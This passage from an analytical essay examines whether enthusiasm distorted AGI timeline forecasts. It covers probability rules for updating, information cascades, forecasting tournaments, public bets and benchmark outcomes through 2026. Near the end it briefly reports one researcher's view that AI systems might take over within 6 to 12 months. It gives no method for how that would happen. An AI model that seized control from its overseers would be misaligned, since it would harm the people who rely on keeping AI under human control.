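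Anthis and colleagues used statistical models to relate people's answers to how often they used AI and how often they read or watched media about it. The models account for age, gender and other recorded characteristics, but they cannot account for unmeasured differences, such as a lifelong interest in science fiction.

None of these studies isolates the effect of media coverage or personal use on the dates people expect. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, note a lack of high-quality tracking studies of public opinion about AI. An experiment could have recruited people who had never used ChatGPT, given a random half of them access for a month, and then asked everyone what date they expected. This would have been easiest in early 2023, when most American adults had not yet tried an AI tool.

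## How can one tell whether enthusiasm moved a forecast?

Nobody ran an experiment like that on the forecasters of 2022, so anyone who suspects that enthusiasm swayed them has to look for evidence in their forecasts. Probability theory helps a little. A sensible forecast can jump when news arrives, but the forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move on average.

### The rule

Suppose that Farah, an invented forecaster, gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040. A laboratory will publish an important result next month. She sees a 25% chance of a breakthrough, after which she would say 70%, and a 75% chance of a disappointment, after which she would say 30%. The average of her possible future answers is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%, the same as her answer today. If it came to 50%, she would already have reason to say 50%. For any probability p:

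p today = the expected value of p tomorrow

The rule applies to the average change in a forecast, so the more likely direction may still be obvious. Farah will probably lower her forecast next month, because disappointment is more likely than a breakthrough, but a breakthrough would raise it by more than disappointment would lower it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of a boat passenger who sees an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile ahead there will be a sign if the river is safe. Most likely there will be no sign, and the risk will rise to 10%. The passenger can therefore be fairly sure of becoming slightly more worried.

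A careful forecaster's probability has at most a 1-in-x chance of ever growing x times larger. Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% in 2020 to 35% later, so in 2020 she should have given at most a 43% chance that it would ever get that high. A rise of this size is ordinary for a careful forecaster and is not by itself a sign of enthusiasm.

Median dates are harder to judge because time alone moves them, as it did for the invented forecasters Anna and Ben. Pruss (2023) retells Alan Hájek's story of a cable installer who will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. If every minute is equally likely and he hasn't come by 10 a.m., the chance of an afternoon visit has risen from 50% to 67% without any news. The rule still holds, because there was also a 25% chance that he would come by 10 a.m., which would have cut the chance of an afternoon visit to zero. In the same way, time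 passing without AGI pushes its median date later, but the AGI dates forecast in 2022 and 2023 moved earlier.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule into a test that works even if nobody knows what news the forecaster received. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a sensible forecaster, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

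Their example is a person who forecasts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads:

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to zero. In general, if a forecast goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). This averages zero because q equals p on average.

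Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2040 goes from 30% to 60% and back to 30%. Movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen. The changes could reflect excitement followed by second thoughts, but a sensible forecaster could also make them after a startling demonstration in May and a report in July that it had been rigged. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula for a single series of forecasts, the person would have to make this round trip about 14 times before an observer could rule out sensible forecasting with 95% confidence.

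With many forecasts, lucky and unlucky runs of news cancel out, and even a small amount of excess movement becomes visible. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to have the same problem on others, so the tendency seems to be a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers had removed very rapid changes. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, found that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved about five times as much as they should have.

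Excess movement may come from overreacting to news or from forgetting what one knew before, and either could fairly be called enthusiasm. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, the same person could have overreacted to a funny picture from DALL-E 2 and underreacted to Minerva's jump in competition mathematics.

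This test doesn't work on the published AGI dates because it requires the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2040. A move from 2047 to 2032 may be large or small, depending on how wide a range of dates the forecaster had in mind. Someone with the full probability curves could still test them, using variance as the measure of uncertainty. But the rule applies to one person's beliefs, and a website's median also moves when different people join, as probably happened on Metaculus in April 2022.

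Individual histories avoid that problem but are seldom tidy. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists old statements by Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022. They suggest that his median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 in December 2022. The median moved 43 years earlier in total, and 40 of those years came before 2021, so the generative AI boom can't have caused most of the change. All four changes were to earlier dates, but if earlier and later were equally likely each time, four in the same direction would still happen one time in eight. The first two medians are also rough guesses from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the 2030 date was for a "point of no return", not AGI itself.

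### Predicting the predictors

In July 2020, Metaculus opened a question asking what AGI date top forecasters would give on 1 July 2022, so people had almost two years to predict a shift in opinion. The 81 people who answered had a median of May 2035, almost five years later than the June 2030 date that top forecasters gave. The middle half of their probability ran from May 2031 to October 2040.

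About two-thirds of that error was avoidable. On 21 April 2022, five days before the question closed, the whole community's date for weakly general AI was already January 2032, more than three years earlier than the date the 81 forecasters expected the top forecasters to give in July. Unless the 81 thought the top forecasters were much more cautious than everyone else, their answers should have been near 2032 too. Many had probably answered months before and never updated their answers. That neglect would be easy to mistake for bias if one saw only the result. Even the whole error is weak evidence that forecasters were predictably late, because a good forecaster should see the answer fall in the earliest quarter of the range one time in four.

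On 18 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) meant watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions". He wondered whether Metaculus would give a saner forecast if asked to predict what its own forecast would be three years later. On 12 May, after DeepMind released Gato, he mocked the forecasters again for needing such an obvious prompt to update.

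Jotto999 replied that Yudkowsky had published no forecasts that anyone could score. In Jotto999's view, a track record needs predictions made in advance, with probabilities and terms clear enough that people agree on what happened, and enough cases to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had declined to name years, partly because he feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Jotto999's post that his April remark had implied the date would move again within three years, and that it had moved about as far again within a month. He claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre objected that if the date had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. A commenter called artifex argued that the median jumped about so much that a five-year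 drop at some point in three years was almost certain anyway. Artifex gave an 80% chance that Metaculus' stricter AGI date would become five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would become five years later. Both happened, as the date went from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and was March 2038 when artifex checked again.

Zack Davis gave the best defence of Yudkowsky: Yudkowsky had accepted after AlphaGo, in 2016, that deep learning worked, so he learned nothing new from the models of 2022. Kokotajlo agreed that Metaculus should have moved sooner, since Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. They may well be right, and Yudkowsky implied the correct direction, because the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved from 2033 in April 2022 to 2027 in the summer of 2025. But calling other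 people's forecasts predictably wrong is a claim about the average of their future forecasts, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for that average.

He did make one bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One of them put the chance at 8% and the other at 16%. If an AI won gold, the one who said 16% would deserve to gain credibility relative to the other by a factor of two. If none did, the one who said 8% would gain by less than a tenth. Christiano expected the result to be mostly noise. The bet was still more informative than the argument about the tweets, because both men had said in advance what would count against them.

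In the comments on Leong's post of March 2023, one reader plotted every past median for the stricter question and fitted a straight line to predict later forecasts. The predicted date had been getting earlier by 5.5 years per year. If that continued, it would match the current date on 9 October 2025, which the commenter read as the date of AGI. Using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the predicted date moved earlier by 16 years per year, and the two would match on 31 October 2023.

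The first line fitted badly because it implies a median of about 2040 in late March 2023, when the actual median was around 2033. The second line passes close to 2033, so it described the latest forecasts better, but it gave an even worse answer. Another commenter saw one steep step in early 2022, with fairly flat stretches on both sides, rather than a steady slope.

Even a perfect fit would not have justified extending the line. If forecasters knew that their date would fall by 5.5 years a year, they should have moved it to the end of the line at once, which would have ended the trend. Extending the line assumes that they will keep making the same error and that AGI will arrive at the moment they finish correcting it. The calculation uses no information about computers or training methods. When October 2025 came, no AI had passed the question's tests, and the median forecast that summer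 had been July 2032.

### Copying other people

Forecasters also learn from each other, which is sensible but can go wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, described how a group of reasonable people can all copy the same mistake. Suppose that people announce, one after another, whether they think AGI will come within 20 years. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and anyone who finds both answers equally likely goes with their own evidence.

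1. The first two people both get it right in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both get it wrong in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Otherwise they disagree.
2. If they agree, they are both wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%.
3. The third person sees two announcements for "soon", say, and has evidence for "late". Two pieces of evidence outweigh one, so there is still a 70% chance that "soon" is right, and the third person says "soon".
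4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said "soon" whatever their own evidence was. The third announcement therefore adds nothing, and the fourth person follows the first two as well. So does everyone after that.

A hundred people may then all agree based on two people's evidence, with a 16% chance of being wrong. If they had voted in secret, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

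*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2021 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, adds that this kind of agreement is fragile. Everyone can work out how little information it rests on, so a modest piece of public evidence may overturn it. The stricter Metaculus date was fragile in the summer of 2022, when it moved seven years further into the future in about two months. But a strict cascade is unlikely on Metaculus, because forecasters enter a whole probability curve. Someone with evidence for a late date can shift their curve partway towards it, and the next person sees some of that evidence reflected in the combined forecast.

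Partial copying, or anchoring on the displayed date, is more plausible, and at least one forecaster on the weakly general question admitted to it. Suppose the site shows 2040, news arrives that would justify 2030, and everyone enters the midpoint between their own view and the displayed date. The median moves to 2035, then to mid-2032 when people next revise, and then to early 2031. This trend towards earlier dates looks exciting, but it continues long after the news because people were too cautious. This may be what Yudkowsky was complaining about. Enthusiasm should instead make the date overshoot and then come back.

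Judged this way, the surveys of AI researchers look more like slow catching up than excitement, since their date for HLMI went from 2060 to 2047 and then 2042. But steady good news about AI or a change in who answered would produce the same pattern. The Metaculus record looks more like overshooting. The date for weakly general AI went from 2032 to 2047 and back to 2032 in the 20 months before the end of April 2022, so forecasters had probably overreacted to GPT-3, the quiet year after it or that spring's announcements. The later move from January 2026 back to April 2027 may reflect a small overshoot after ChatGPT and GPT-4, or only the usual drift.

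### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Even if nobody exaggerates, published predictions can be earlier than typical opinion. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People prefer to say things that others don't already believe, and a danger ten years away makes a better subject for a book than one a century away. Those who expect quick progress in AI are also more likely to make it their career. A book's subject can also affect which predictions appear in it. If ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century, those who expect it before 2050 will include it. The others have no reason to mention it, so a reader who collects predictions from the ten books will find only early ones.

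To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2051 for AI researchers' public statements and 2062 for a set of interviews. Among researchers who worked specifically on AGI, the dates in one survey were seven years later than those in public statements, and the dates in another were two years earlier. AI Impacts puts the overall effect at less than a decade, which is far too little to explain why Musk and Carmack gave dates about 30 years earlier than the median surveyed researcher in 2022. But those two got attention because their dates were early, so their forecasts are not a representative sample of public statements.

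Financial and professional interests are easier to identify than to measure. De Freitas and Sequoia had a stake in the technology they praised, and Carmack raised $20 million for an AGI company in the same year he gave his 60% forecast. On the other side, a failure of pure deep learning would vindicate Marcus. LeCun's doubts about scaling were awkward for Meta but favoured the research he wanted to do.

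One result in the dataset is consistent with enthusiasm moving forecasts. Among predictions made since 2000, the median for AGI researchers was 2033, 18 years earlier than for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may have talked up their own field, joined it because they already thought AGI was close, or known more about it. An anonymous survey removes most of the reward for saying something striking, and a bet penalizes being wrong, so such forecasts deserve somewhat more trust than statements to the press. A forecaster's interest in AGI is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

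### Always twenty years away

If dates follow enthusiasm or habit more than evidence, the pattern should be visible in old predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI for about the time they expect to die, so that it might arrive in time to save them. The data did not support this, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that people always predict AI about 20 years ahead. This fit the data better, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15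 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They mention one possible motive, that a date 20 years off makes a researcher's work seem relevant now but can't be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

Their best-known conclusion was that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. It rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that it relied on an expert's intuition. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons that day. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

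| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a great deal, though some contain very few people. Armstrong still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "others".

The collection also contained duplicates and entries that were not about general AI. In one case people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, and the data included those who said yes but left out those who said later or never. After cleaning and a few additions, AI Impacts had 65 predictions instead of 95. In the cleaned data, the year of a prediction had almost no relation to how many years away the forecaster put AI (a correlation of 0.13). AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* treats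 this as weak evidence that forecasters take little account of new evidence when they make new predictions. If the expected date keeps slipping, as in Platt's law, forecasters could have predicted that change. But most of the predictions were made within two decades of each other, so there was little time for the wait to shrink.

Not all the forecasts of 2022 fell in the popular range. The surveyed researchers' date was 37 years away, and by December the Metaculus date for weakly general AI was less than five years away. Cotra's median of 2040 was 18 years away, within the range. But her median had been 30 years away two years earlier, and she had published both the calculation and her reasons for the change, so readers could dispute the steps without guessing how enthusiastic she was.

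## How accurate have the forecasts of 2022 proved?

Most of the AGI dates that forecasters gave in 2022 are still in the future, so their accuracy is not yet known. But forecasters also predicted results with nearer deadlines, such as benchmark scores and a mathematics medal. Many of those deadlines have passed, and the forecasters usually underestimated AI progress.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, the competition problems on which Minerva later did so well, and MMLU, the exam-style question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The other two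 tested vision. In Something Something v2 a model has to recognise what a person is doing with an object in a short video, and in adversarial CIFAR-10 it has to classify small pictures that have been altered slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
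| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters had thought scores as high as the actual ones on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. They overestimated progress only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness, or how well a system keeps working when somebody tries to break it. That fits Marcus's complaint that reliability lags behind average performance, though one benchmark is weak evidence for it.

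The size of the error on MATH depended partly on luck. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on the day of the deadline. If it had waited one more day, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters also gave ranges of scores, which should have allowed for a jump because MATH was new and few teams had tried it. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

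Part of the problem was Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who had taken part, thought this might have made his MMLU forecast worse. But he was 90% sure that the real MATH score would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on the range. In 2022, Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

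Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were aggressive, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Steinhardt did much better the next year. On 17 July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, with reasons. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance of a lower one. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, and he had given a 66% chance of a lower score. Both results were well within his range. The Metaculus community did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU score. Steinhardt had warned them that their median of 72.5% looked too low, since merely combining the strengths of Minerva and Chinchilla would give 74.2%. One participant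 wondered whether some people had never updated their answers from the year before.

As Steinhardt said, two test scores are a very small sample. His reasons also held up fairly well, although he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. He had also just seen forecasters underestimate Minerva, which was a strong reason to predict higher scores.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

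From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament on dangers to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It had 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters and experts first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups, and then debated them in mixed groups. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

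It is difficult to reward forecasters for accuracy when the answer may not be known until 2100, so for long-range questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

Hadshar (2023) published the tournament's AI dates in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* To count as "advanced AI" in the tournament, a system had to pass three of the four tests in Metaculus' stricter question and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the fourth, building a model car. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

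| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Chance that he does so by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |

When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Metaculus community's date for its stricter question was 2040. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later, even though their target was easier. The experts' dates are less reliable than they might appear in the table, because only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

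As participants discussed their forecasts over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' dates grew by 35%.

Even these forecasters seem not to have had settled timelines. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI to substitute fully for human labour or to have a comparable effect. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least a 50% chance by then, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make an event less likely. The survey was unpaid, and people presumably answered quickly.

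### Scoring the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of the AI questions were about MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a reading test based on long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

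| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. They put the chance of AI success at the Olympiad at 2.3%, lower than either Christiano (8%) or Yudkowsky (at least 16%), who had a bet on it.

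The four mistakes were related, because language models became much better at reasoning and anyone who had failed to expect that would have done badly on all four questions. Steinhardt noticed that superforecasters began the tournament with a 95th percentile of only 55% for MATH in 2024, because they had missed Minerva's result. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress again.

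Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts seem to have expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI. It is therefore hard to draw a general rule from the AI results, such as trusting whichever group expects more of a technology.

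The typical individual also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where assuming no change works well. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

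### A bet against short timelines

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu answered the LessWrong post that had called for a "short-timelines fire alarm". Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a set date:

1. AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU.
2. A developer trains a single model with more than 10^30 operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to buy from cloud companies.
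3. AI scores over 90% on MATH without a calculator.
4. AI solves over 80% of the competition-level APPS programming problems at the first attempt.
5. AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
6. A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

For a deadline of 1 January 2026 they offered even odds, and a man who called himself Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500. For 1 January 2030 they wanted odds of three to one in their favour. Nathan Helm-Burger accepted, risking $1,500 to win $500. If p is the chance that at least two of the seven things happen by 2030, his average gain in dollars was

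500p − 1500(1 − p) = 2000p − 1500

which is positive only if p is above 75%. Several readers complained that this hardly tested the original post, whose author had claimed only a probability of more than 30%. Someone could believe that and sensibly refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the seven milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely than 30%.

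Another objection was that winnings are worthless to someone who expects to be dead. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan had avoided this problem in an earlier wager. Caplan paid upfront, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay him with winnings if the world still existed in 2030.

Minerva quickly led Barnett to lower his estimated chances of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. At 25%, he could expect only to break even on the later bet. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Barnett did not think he had technically lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% on all 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought that he would almost certainly lose, and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting.

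Barnett later said that he had taken other people's word that MATH was hard. When he downloaded it, he found that many of the problems needed only routine calculation, and that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, which was already out of date. The tests in APPS could accept incorrect programs. Training budgets would have met their condition if the existing trend had continued for another three and a half years. Of the seven milestones, he still thought he had been right about the dishwashing robot. Three years after the bet, one reader observed that AI had met the mathematics and benchmark conditions, but that the dishwashing robot and the reliable Tesla had yet to appear.

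In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, Barnett brought forward his forecasts for two definitions of AGI. His median for a system that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for one that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay the transformation even if the software was impressive.

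### Did forecasters learn?

Most groups of forecasters were still underestimating AI progress several years after 2022. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared a newer set of forecasts with the outcomes of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be too slow. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

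| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

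Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. The surveyed AI researchers' worst forecasts were about mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though fully checking the solution could take years.

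Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had a reason to favor this conclusion, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also reported cautious forecasts that proved right. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, similarly concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert on its present panel is probably underestimating progress substantially.

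Some groups have forecast benchmarks well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted 2025 benchmark results about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Their median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 88%, slightly above the actual 80.9%. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, it was 62%, below the actual 82%. Most respondents had come to the survey through a newsletter about AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. People who follow the field closely may forecast better, or optimists may happen to do well when progress is fast.

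The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the right one, growth at the high end of their forecasts would have produced only $19.2 billion.

### AGI dates in late 2026

Current AGI forecasts still differ by decades.

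| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can fully automate AI research | Probably 2027 |
| Metaculus community | Weakly general AI | September 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
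| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates are earlier than the panel's overall medians would be, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a date on the assumption that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. If someone gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and, assuming it arrives, an even chance that it comes by 2050, their chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%, so their overall median is later than 2050.

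Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has quickly shortened his forecast for AGI. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives his estimates as five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and then two to three years. His company would benefit from the excitement, and he has said that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists pay attention. In April he was still listing unsolved problems, including that models cannot keep learning after training and lose track of information in long tasks. If he is right about 2028, AGI will arrive earlier than the 90% ranges that both groups in the 2022 tournament gave for advanced AI, though he may have had different tests in mind.

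The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in November 2026, after a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's internal measure of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Cotra's main reason for moving her date in 2022 depended on AI helping with research in this way. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration, so AI's share of it is still disputed.

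*Quickly, There's No Time*, an essay from the same month, supports earlier dates but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 a little under 50%. It also repeats Yudkowsky's 2022 complaint that people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. Paul Christiano, the more cautious party in his bet with Yudkowsky, now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

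### From test scores to dates

A surprising result is evidence that AGI will come soon only if the result is more likely in a world where AGI comes soon than in one where it doesn't. Even if superforecasters' predictions for the Mathematical Olympiad were years too late, it doesn't follow that their AGI forecast should move from 2060 to 2040.

Suppose a forecaster named George gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040, or odds of 1 to 4, and a model then makes a huge jump on MATH. If George thinks such a jump was twice as likely in worlds that get AGI by 2040 as in worlds that don't, his odds double to 1 to 2, and his probability rises to 33%. If he then looks through the questions, as Barnett did, and decides that the jump was about equally likely in both kinds of world, he should go back to 20%. This is true however much the jump surprised him, even if he had given it only a 2% chance.

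People who expect AGI at very different times can still agree about benchmarks. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as accurately as those who expected it later. It cites Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what high scores mean for AGI than about how fast scores will rise. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the century would be.

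The strongest evidence that benchmark scores overstate what models can do comes from the AI companies' own records. METR estimates how long a set of software tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. By early 2026 this was about four hours for the best model it had measured, and Todd used Anthropic's capability measure to estimate 30 to 40 hours for the best models later in the year. In November, Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared such estimates with records that OpenAI and Google had published of their own staff's work. In those records, models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam calculated that estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

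Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an employee who knows the company's code may do the same job up to ten times faster. Real tasks also come with vague instructions and broken tools. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for this, but the adjustment is uncertain. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its measured success even as it became more useful.

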